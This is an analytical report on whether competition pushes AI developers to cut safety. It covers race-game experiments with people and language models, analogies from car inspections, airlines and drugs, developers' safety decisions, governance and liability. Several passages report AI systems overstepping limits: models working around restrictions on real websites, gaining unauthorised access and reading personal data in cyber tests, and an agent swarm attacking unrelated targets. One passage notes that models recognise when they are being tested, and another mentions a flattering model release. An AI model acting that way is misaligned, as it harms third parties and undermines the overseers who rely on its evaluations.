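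The three groups had 98, 105 and 138 participants, and all three chose Unsafe more often than Safe. After the first round, they chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. In the sample race, a lead of half a step is worth so much that a higher risk may not change the best choice, which could explain the result.

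The researchers added the 10% group later, and its higher rate is weak evidence that people take more chances when the risk is low. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in an analysis that accounts for pairing and players' backgrounds. About 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% of the other two groups.

Participants seemed to respond more to each other than to the stated risk. By Fernández Domingos and Han's main estimate, someone who had just played Safe and would choose Unsafe half the time if their opponent had also played Safe would choose it about 65% of the time if the opponent had played Unsafe. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed. In the type of analysis they had planned in advance, which gives each pair its own general level of risk-taking, the figure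 is only 57%, and the effect falls just short of statistical significance.

The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker still. If both players have just played Safe, being one step further behind raises a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. This result is barely significant, and it loses significance when the analysis leaves out players' first choices. Players who have just played Unsafe show the opposite pattern and are more likely to play it again when they are ahead.

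The game's rules could produce some of this effect. Only a winner or a tied player can suffer a setback, so a player who is sure to lose earns 1.4 units more by choosing Unsafe and risks nothing. A real developer, however, can cause a disaster even when it is behind its competitors.

### The same race between language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play this game, each against a copy of itself. The models differed from one another far more than the three groups of people did. The first column below covers the first five rounds at all risk levels. The other columns cover whole races, except that the figures for people leave out the first round.

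| Share of choices that were Unsafe | First five rounds | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 nano | 17% | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 54% | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| People | 56% | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
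| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |

The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, while the two GPT models hardly responded to it. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. GPT-5.4 nano's average was close to people's, but unlike them, it was not strongly influenced by its opponent's last move. People also varied more. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into 11 common patterns of play and found all 11 among people, while every Claude Opus 5 race fell into one of two.

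Neither people nor most of the AI models behaved as the theory predicts. Pham and colleagues rebuilt an evolutionary model by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which successful strategies spread through a population. At its main setting, players choose Unsafe 99.2% of the time at the lowest risk, 98.0% at the middle level and 1.9% at the highest. Claude Opus 5 came closest to this sharp switch.

Instructions had a larger effect than the race. Pham and colleagues told some models that the executive they were playing was cautious or fond of risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. A company that let an AI agent make such decisions could therefore get nearly any level of caution it asked for. In the original experiment with people, players' attitude to risk, measured by a choice of gambles, made almost no difference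 to how they played.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It answered 97.4% of questions about the rules correctly but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. They did not give this test to the seven models in the table.

### What the races leave out

In both experiments, unsafe players risk only their own earnings, and nobody outside the race can be harmed. The experiments therefore cannot show how people weigh profit against harm to strangers. Participants might take more risks if the harm fell on others, or fewer if they felt guilty about it.

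The stakes were also small. Participants, who were volunteers from the research platform Prolific with an average age of 28, received £2 for about 20 minutes and could earn up to £5 more. Nothing was at stake for the models. Unlike a company's managers, the participants had no shareholders, colleagues, lawyers or reputation to consider. They also could not talk to their opponent or agree to slow down, whereas managers may know their competitors well.

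The experiment shows that people take risks in a race with a large prize for the winner, and suggests that they take more when their opponent does. It does not show that competition made anyone less careful, because every participant had a competitor. Its most important omission is a group with the same choices and rewards but no rival, which researchers would need to measure the effect of competition itself.

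### When the customer wants the unsafe product

In vehicle emissions testing, the car's owner usually wants it to pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in where the owner takes it. Someone who uses an AI tool to make sexual images of a real person without their consent would similarly prefer a careless supplier.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 garages in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not compete on price. They stood to gain repair work. The owner of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, spent over $2,200 a year on service and repairs, and garages typically kept about half of such spending as gross profit. Failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return the following year.

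Each extra competitor within 0.2 miles of a garage raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so each extra competitor led a garage to pass about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. Mechanics could do this by erasing the fault codes in a car's computer shortly before the test.

Comparisons between garages indicate that competition probably caused the leniency. Some garages test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, and have no customers to lose. They did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition also had little effect on how leniently garages tested luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. It had the strongest effect on new garages, which had few regular customers.

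Bennett and colleagues cite other studies estimating that garages in California, Mexico and New York fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed an older type of test. The extra cheating that comes with one more competitor is small by comparison. A garage has a reason to please its customers even if it has only one rival, so reducing the number of competitors would probably not stop most of the cheating. New York audited garages nearly 7,000 times in 2010 and revoked or suspended 175 licences, but that did not stop it either.

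In *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, Habte and Holm (2022) examined 22.5 million car inspections carried out in Sweden between 2010 and 2015. They found that stations in highly competitive areas were more lenient than others, even though Sweden had designed the market to give stations less reason to cheat. Manufacturers may respond to competition in the same way. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research linking fiercer competition between carmakers to more cheating on emissions.

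### Airlines: safer despite competition

Airline crashes kill the airline's own customers and are widely reported, so passengers, employees and insurers all have strong reasons to avoid a careless airline. When the US government stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, it kept its safety rules and inspectors.

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found no increase in accident risk after deregulation. *Airline Safety* (Barnett and Higgins, 1989) found that flying on the long-established major airlines became about four times safer between the early 1970s and 1977–86, when the risk of death was roughly one in 11 million per flight.

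Most of the new airlines that began flying jets after deregulation had no fatal accidents, but as a group their death risk per flight from 1979 to 1986 was 12 times that of the established airlines. Fatal crashes are so rare that a handful can greatly change the figure for a group of small airlines. *Airline Safety* concludes that flying would probably have become safer still without deregulation. Competition therefore did some harm, but improvements in aircraft and air traffic control outweighed it.

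Rose mainly asked whether airlines become less safe when they earn less. She compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) in the previous year. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher went with a 7.4% lower accident rate, or about 3.2 accidents per million departures instead of 3.4. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. This makes it less likely that the link arises because some airlines have better managers, who are good at both safety and making money.

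Small airlines accounted for most of the effect. Rose's estimates imply that a fall of 5 percentage points in their margin raises their accident rate by 11% to 15%. She found no clear link at the largest airlines, perhaps because they could borrow more easily or because regulators watched them more closely.

Later research complicates this result. Madsen studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found them safest when their profits were far above or far below their recent level, according to Brigham Young University. For every 10% by which an airline beat or missed its profit goal, its chance of an accident was 7% lower. Managers who are close to a target may be tempted to spend a little less on maintenance to reach it, but they have less reason to do so when they will miss it by a wide margin.

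The leading AI developers are large, like the airlines where Rose found no link, but some of them lose money. Rose's results might make us worry most about a developer that is short of cash, and Madsen's about one that is about to narrowly meet or narrowly miss the forecast it gave investors. We can't infer from either study how large these effects would be in AI.

Airlines also had many chances to learn, because investigators could examine each crash, find the fault and have every airline fix it. AI developers might not get the chance to learn from a catastrophe in this way.

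### Why drug makers wait

Drug makers compete to be first with a new treatment and can earn billions if they succeed, yet they rarely sell a drug they haven't tested, mainly because that is illegal. In 1937, an American company sold a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent without testing its safety, and more than 100 people died. The next year, Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, and in 1962 it also required them to show that the drug worked.

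Requiring approval before sale removes the reward for early release that drives the race models. A company that waits for its trial results loses no sales to a competitor that skips its trials, because that competitor can't sell its drug. Companies still hurry, but this mostly affects what they test and how. Budish, Roin and Williams found that companies developing cancer drugs favour trials that produce results quickly.

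American companies can sell dietary supplements without approval, so supplements give some idea of what happens when approval isn't required. Tucker and colleagues (2018) found 776 supplements containing undeclared or unapproved drugs in US regulators' warnings from 2007 to 2016. Many were sold for weight loss or sexual performance, where customers can quickly tell whether a product works but not what is in it. The comparison isn't exact, because many supplement makers are small companies with less to lose than a large drug maker.

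Competition also lowers the quality of some research done before drug trials. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied scientists who work out protein structures, which drug designers use. The most promising proteins attracted the most competition, and scientists finished those structures sooner but made them less accurate. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first.

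Liability gives drug makers another reason to be careful after a drug is approved. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes, and later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits. Buyers are also unusually well informed. Doctors, hospitals and insurers can compare trial results before prescribing a drug or paying for it, although patients can't judge its safety themselves.

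General-purpose AI does not meet the first of these conditions in the US or the European Union, where developers can release a new model without a regulator's approval. The rules are stricter for some specific uses. In the US, for instance, a company that sells AI software for diagnosing disease may need permission from the agency that also approves drugs.

AI only partly meets the liability condition. People are suing developers, but it is often hard to prove that a model caused the harm. The Vioxx claimants could cite a trial that compared the drug with a placebo, while someone who blames a chatbot for a relative's death usually has only the conversations as evidence.

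Business customers know a lot about how well a model does their own work, but far less about its risks to other people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that in summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded seven developers on their preparedness for extreme risks from future AI, and none got more than a D. These grades cover companies' plans and research, so a bank choosing between two models would learn little from them about how often each one causes harm.

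## What have AI developers done when safety and revenue conflicted?

Developers have given up revenue for safety in some cases and cut safety work in others. Where the cost of caution is known, it was small compared with the company's sales. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew the promise that might have cost the most, which was to stop building a model if safeguards fell short.

The table compares 11 cases using the same four questions. In the first six, the developer seems to have yielded to commercial or competitive pressure. In the last five, the developer accepted some loss.

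| Developer and date | Safety step at stake | What it would cost | Decision | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, February 2025 | Refusing weapons and surveillance work | Government contracts | Dropped its promise to refuse | Global competition over AI |
| Google, March 2025 | Safety report at launch | A later launch | Published about three weeks late | The model was experimental |
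| OpenAI, April 2025 | Keeping safeguards that a rival lacks | Sales lost to that rival | Allowed itself to relax them | A rival's release can change the overall risk |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Longer testing | Later launches | Gave some testers only days | Automation saves time |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Guarding models against skilled insiders | Tighter controls on staff | Left insiders out of its standard | Insiders add little to the danger |
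| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pausing if safeguards fall short | Falling behind rivals | Withdrew the promise | Pausing alone could make the world less safe |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | More tests of an open-weight model | Little direct revenue | Delayed it about three weeks | Nobody can recall released weights |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Limits on military use | Federal sales | Refused the Pentagon's terms | Unreliable weapons, threat to democracy |
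| Anthropic, April 2026 | Restricting a model skilled at hacking | Not disclosed | Sold it only to selected organisations | Defenders needed time to fix flaws |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Keeping tests off the live internet | Not disclosed | Suspended access | Models had acted on real websites |
| OpenAI, reported December 2026 | Pausing work on its strongest models | Not disclosed | Paused | Safety and security work |

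### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. In April 2025 the company added an exception, explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, under which it can adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

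OpenAI may never use its permission to relax safeguards, and having to announce any change makes it harder to do so quietly. But the test of overall risk is weaker than it looks, because increases that seem minor individually can add up. Suppose a careless rival has already created a 5% chance of disaster, and relaxing OpenAI's safeguards would add half a percentage point, which may seem minor in comparison. If four developers all reason this way, together they add two percentage points.

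OpenAI's executives, who are also responsible for revenue, make the final decision on safeguards in most cases. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, leadership can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the outcome.

Anthropic had a similar exception before OpenAI did. GovAI traces it to the first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, where it covered only an "extreme emergency". In the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic widened it to cover any case where a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

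Even so, many readers took that policy as a firm promise to pause development if Anthropic could not keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026. It had found that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that the US government had shifted its focus from safety to competitiveness. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic itself also told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

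Anthropic's defence in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is that pausing alone could backfire, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and a careful developer that fell behind would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Gan's race model gives some reason to doubt this, since in it one developer's restraint still makes the race somewhat safer. But all developers in the model start out equally careful, so it leaves out the danger that worries Anthropic most, which is that less careful developers would take the lead.

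Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. Broadly, a model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research would be doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will also delay if all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk and Anthropic cannot yet match them. Neither promise applies if Anthropic and two competitors have such models and one competitor is careless, because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and its competitors aren't all careful. The race models predict the most pressure to cut safety in this case, and Anthropic promises only that it "would strongly consider" pausing.

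GovAI's reviewers disliked the change at first, because a pause would have been a credible warning to governments and other companies. They came to see it more favourably because they had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would break or use an exception to avoid. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and began publishing regular reports on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. But it gave up a commitment to future safeguards, which would probably have cost more than the present ones.

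### Less testing and late reports

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester recalled that they had found some dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* linked the reports of shorter testing to OpenAI's revised risk framework, which relies more on automated testing.

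A shorter testing period can include just as many tests, because a computer can run overnight what once took people weeks. However, automation helps least with dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Bengio and colleagues also found that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly because models more often recognise that they are in a test, which is a reason to spend more time on testing. The same month, OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o although some testers had doubts.

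Several developers also released models before telling the public how they had tested them. TechCrunch (2025) reported that Google's safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared weeks after the model did. OpenAI published no separate safety report for GPT-4.1, which it called "not a frontier model", and xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without one. A missing report doesn't prove that the developer skipped the tests. But writing a report costs very little compared with training a model, so a developer that releases a model before its report is ready puts a high value on launching a few weeks sooner.

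Anthropic narrowed a safety requirement shortly before having to meet it. On 22 May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and theft. Eight days earlier it had excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. The company argued that biological attacks become more likely when many people can use a model without safeguards, and that this would probably happen through users bypassing the safeguards rather than through theft by one of the few employees able to steal the model. The argument is reasonable, but the timing makes it hard to know whether Anthropic would have reached the same conclusion without a model waiting for release.

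OpenAI's record in 2026 is more disputed. In August the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its safety framework while a new model, Astra, approached the framework's most serious cybersecurity category.

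OpenAI did apply its strict category, Critical, to Astra, although changing the rules when a valuable product is about to trigger them invites suspicion. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, made Astra the first model OpenAI had rated Critical. The rating means that, with the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. It required stronger safeguards.

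### Costs that developers accepted

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest case of a developer refusing business. The US government wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei argued publicly that current models were too unreliable for these weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values.

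In February 2026 President Trump announced that he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon named the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against protected speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

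The contract was worth up to $200 million, or about eight days of Anthropic's revenue at its end-of-2025 rate. The designation could cost Anthropic far more, because it may also deter private companies. Anthropic tells investors that customers may delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. Nobody has published an estimate of sales lost this way. Anthropic's revenue run rate grew ninefold between December 2025 and October 2026 despite the dispute.

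The refusal also brought Anthropic good publicity and a burst of app downloads, but it is hard to explain as a sales tactic because the company could not have known that it would gain more than it lost. A year earlier, by contrast, Google had removed from its published principles a promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance.

Restricting or delaying a release probably costs developers less in some cases than it seems to. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair software flaws before attackers had similar tools. But *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic has acknowledged underestimating how much computing it would need, and a company short of computing loses fewer sales by restricting an expensive model. OpenAI planned to give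 away the model it delayed in July 2025.

OpenAI's pause may have been more expensive. The company says it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that this carried a competitive cost, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It has not put a figure on that cost. On the assumptions used earlier for a developer of Anthropic's size, delaying a new model by a month would cost a company with OpenAI's third-quarter sales about $730 million:

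$3.33 billion × (10% + 1% × 12) ≈ $730 million

That figure applies only if the pause delayed a product by a month. If OpenAI made up the time later, the pause cost it much less.

Anthropic suspended live internet access after a series of failures. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Separately, Mills reports, four of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, a model took administrator control and read someone's personal information.

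After the October report, Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. This makes its tests less realistic and may slow its work, but takes no product off the market. The company also had a strong commercial reason to act, because it was about to sell shares to the public and another incident could have embarrassed it.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Investors in Anthropic accept from the start that it may not always seek the highest profit. Anthropic tells them in the opening pages of its prospectus that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance their financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. Its directors can therefore approve safety work that never pays for itself, though the law doesn't specify how much profit they should give up.

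Anthropic also acknowledges a conflict in its business. It needs the best models to succeed, but warns that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Caution also carries risks for shareholders, because the company's views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

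Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to sound like a normal company. Anthropic devotes more than 90 pages to risk and mentions threats to humanity's existence, but companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a long list is weak evidence of what a company will do. A promise to give up revenue would be stronger evidence, but it might also lower the share price.

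*Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) criticizes the company's prospectus for presenting problems such as job losses and rogue agents as possible costs to Anthropic without counting the harm to everyone else. Chakravorti wants the company to publish a second statement covering that harm.

Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will take the other steps toward slowing down only if the whole industry does. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that the company's June 2026 call for a slowdown also applied only if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the deal.

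In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and wrote that developers must slow down. One of his two reasons was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic committed to taking only one of the plan's three steps on its own, which was to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Amodei argued that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Coordination is a sensible way to end a race, but relying on it means that Anthropic has not promised to bear the commercial cost of slowing down alone.

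In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that Anthropic has already given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" on many occasions. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this sets it back in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't. He also suspects that circumstances sometimes force its choice in ways outsiders can't see.

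### Two people who left

Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and resigned that September. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). He told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving, The State of AI reported.

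Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, but judged current models low-risk. He was giving a personal estimate, not replying for the company. In his September essay, Amodei accepts part of Coxon's criticism by blaming commercial incentives for making the dangers worse, but he argues that building AI carefully is better than leaving the work to others.

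By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

In his job, Robinson would have seen how much time the company allowed for testing and what it left out of its reports. Coxon had been at Anthropic for less than a year, but his account is useful because he doesn't accuse his colleagues of bad faith. He describes people who care about safety and still can't protect it from competition, as the race models predict.

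Resignations are also a biased sample of staff opinion, because people who think their company balances safety and revenue well have no reason to leave in public, and those who disagree may keep quiet to protect their shares or careers. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, with their vested shares at stake. Anthropic's policy now rules out agreements that would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

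### How much do developers spend on safety?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI discloses its total spending on safety. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing risks, but gives no percentage. GovAI suggested that Anthropic commit to a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals, which Anthropic could have done without revealing anything about its models.

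The few available numbers cover only parts of the work:

- OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, Constantin reports. For every $100 of computing that OpenAI monitors this way, it pays for another $20. The total depends on how much of its work it monitors.
- In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing it had secured so far to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received it. By then OpenAI had disbanded the team.
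- Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found in 2024 that about 2% of AI research papers concerned safety. This includes work at universities and leaves out whatever developers don't publish.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* grades developers on what they do and publish, not on how much they spend, so a good grade may reflect thorough documents as much as a large budget. Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest overall grade, a C+, in the December 2025 edition.

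In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the value that US regulators place on preventing a death, about $10 million. On that basis, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US output per person. If the risk is spread over 20 years, removing it would be worth up to $5,000 per person a year.

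The full calculation also depends on how much the spending reduces the danger. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of national output a year is often justified, even if people care only about those now alive. For comparison, he estimates that the US gave up about 4% of its output in response to Covid-19, when the risk of death was roughly 0.3%.

Jones's 1% of US output is a little over $300 billion a year. The developers' accounts can't show how much of that they supply, but their total expenses set an upper limit. Anthropic had operating expenses of $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI had about $23.5 billion. At that rate, if both companies spent their entire budgets on safety, they would supply about $164 billion a year, or just over half of Jones's 1%. If they spent a tenth of their budgets on safety, which would be a generous share, they would supply about 5% of the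 $300 billion.

Developers aren't necessarily responsible for the whole gap, because Jones's figure is for society as a whole, and governments and universities would pay part of it. Income lost by slowing AI down might also count towards the figure, as lost output did during the pandemic. Some safety work, such as training on human feedback, also improves the product, and accountants might disagree about which budget it belongs to. A lower estimate of the danger would reduce the figure too. Even so, the figure would have to be about 20 times too high for a tenth of these two budgets to be enough.

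### Decisions the public never sees

The public usually learns about a model when its developer releases it. A developer that delays a release because a test went badly has little reason to announce the delay, and doing so might alarm customers or help competitors. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for safety research while it was ahead of what others had released. The public knows about this decision only because Anthropic explained it in *Core Views on AI Safety* in March 2023, months after ChatGPT had taken the lead in the market.

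Selective publicity can make the less careful of two companies look more careful. Suppose each faces 20 choices a year between speed and safety. The first chooses safety 15 times but announces only three of those choices, and journalists find out about all five times it chose speed. The second chooses safety five times, announces all five, and hides all but three of the 15 times it chose speed. The public would then know of three times the first company chose safety and five times it chose speed, compared with five and three for the second.

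Even a complete record of developers' decisions wouldn't show what caused them. OpenAI might have shortened its tests because of competition, because automation made them faster, or both. Anthropic gave several reasons for withdrawing its promise to pause, and it might have withdrawn the promise even without rivals, because the tests were unreliable. Restraint may also benefit a company. For example, refusing the Pentagon's terms might have helped Anthropic recruit staff.

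Researchers could learn more from the timing of decisions. If competition shortens testing, a developer should cut more days from its testing schedule in the weeks after a rival's launch than at other times, even when the models are similar and the tests haven't changed. Checking this requires records of when the developer finished training each model, what its safety staff asked for and when the model went on sale. Outsiders don't have these records, but embedded evaluators with an employee's access might be able to see them. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, who could count how many releases safety staff asked to delay and how often managers agreed.

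## Can ownership, liability, insurance or regulation change the incentives?

A law requiring approval before release would do the most to remove the reward for launching early, but in early December 2026 neither the US nor the European Union had one for general-purpose AI. Owners can also change the incentives by accepting lower profits. Courts and insurers can make developers pay for the harm they cause, but only up to what the developers and their insurers can afford. Developers can agree to slow down together if competition law allows it and each can check what the others are doing.

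### Who can choose safety over profit?

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit with a public purpose. Delaware law allows directors to approve safety work that loses money but does little to require it. Only shareholders, not people injured by the company's products, can sue directors for getting the balance wrong, and judges will usually accept any informed, rational decision by directors with no personal stake in it. A company can also give up the status, as xAI had done by May 2024, about a year after Elon Musk founded it as a benefit corporation in Nevada.

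Anthropic has added two special shares that carry votes but no right to profits. One belongs to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees generally elect and remove a majority of the directors and are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The other belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

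| Group at Anthropic | How it could order or prevent a delay | What limits it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Managers | They decide when to release a model | The board can overrule or replace them |
| Directors | They supervise the managers | The trust can replace most of them |
| Trust | It can change the majority of the board | It has no say in daily management or strategy |
| Founders | They hold 50.1% of general votes, and some are also managers | Most of them have to agree |
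| Public shareholders | They can sell their shares | They share at most 49.9% of general votes |
| Amazon and Google | They supply money and computing | Their special class of shares has almost no votes |

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if most of Anthropic's founders can't agree, their share of the votes is split in the same proportions as the public's. That share lapses if fewer than three founders remain at the company for 90 days.

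The trust would find it hard to impose a delay that managers didn't want. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) explains that the trustees' influence comes mainly from choosing directors and giving advice. They would have to hear about the dispute, replace enough directors and wait for the new board to act, and by then the model might be on sale. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. Its four current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

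Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the IPO price. All of them have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion. A 1% fall in the share price would then cost a founder $40 million, a small part of their remaining fortune. That probably makes it easier for them to choose safety, but nobody outside the company could force them to.

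OpenAI's non-profit foundation has more direct formal power. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation kept about 26% of the company and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. OpenAI also agreed with Delaware's attorney general that those directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding on safety and security. A committee of the foundation can halt a release. But at the time of the reorganisation, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would largely have been checking their own decisions.

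Formal power may also fail when staff and investors oppose its use. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. The employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at some $86 billion. The dispute was about more than safety versus profit, but it showed how hard it is for a board to use its legal powers when staff can go and work elsewhere.

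Some investors object that founders with permanent control answer to nobody. Defenders reply that this control protects long-term plans from demands for quick returns, and investors have not obviously suffered. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that US technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market. The figures don't measure whether such companies are more careful. Altman has given a related reason for staying private, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. He said OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions".

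Ownership also doesn't remove competitive pressure. A developer whose owners accept a lower profit still loses customers to a faster rival, and in Gan's race model one developer's restraint achieved only about a quarter of what a rule for all developers would.

### Making developers pay for harm to others

Liability makes a developer pay for the harm it does to strangers. The two cases below compare a safeguard against an ordinary accident with one against a catastrophe. Both assume a developer worth $1.4 trillion that courts hold fully liable.

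| | Ordinary accident | Catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Damage to third parties | $1 billion | $10 trillion |
| Yearly chance without the safeguard | 10% | 0.10% |
| Yearly chance with it | 4% | 0.04% |
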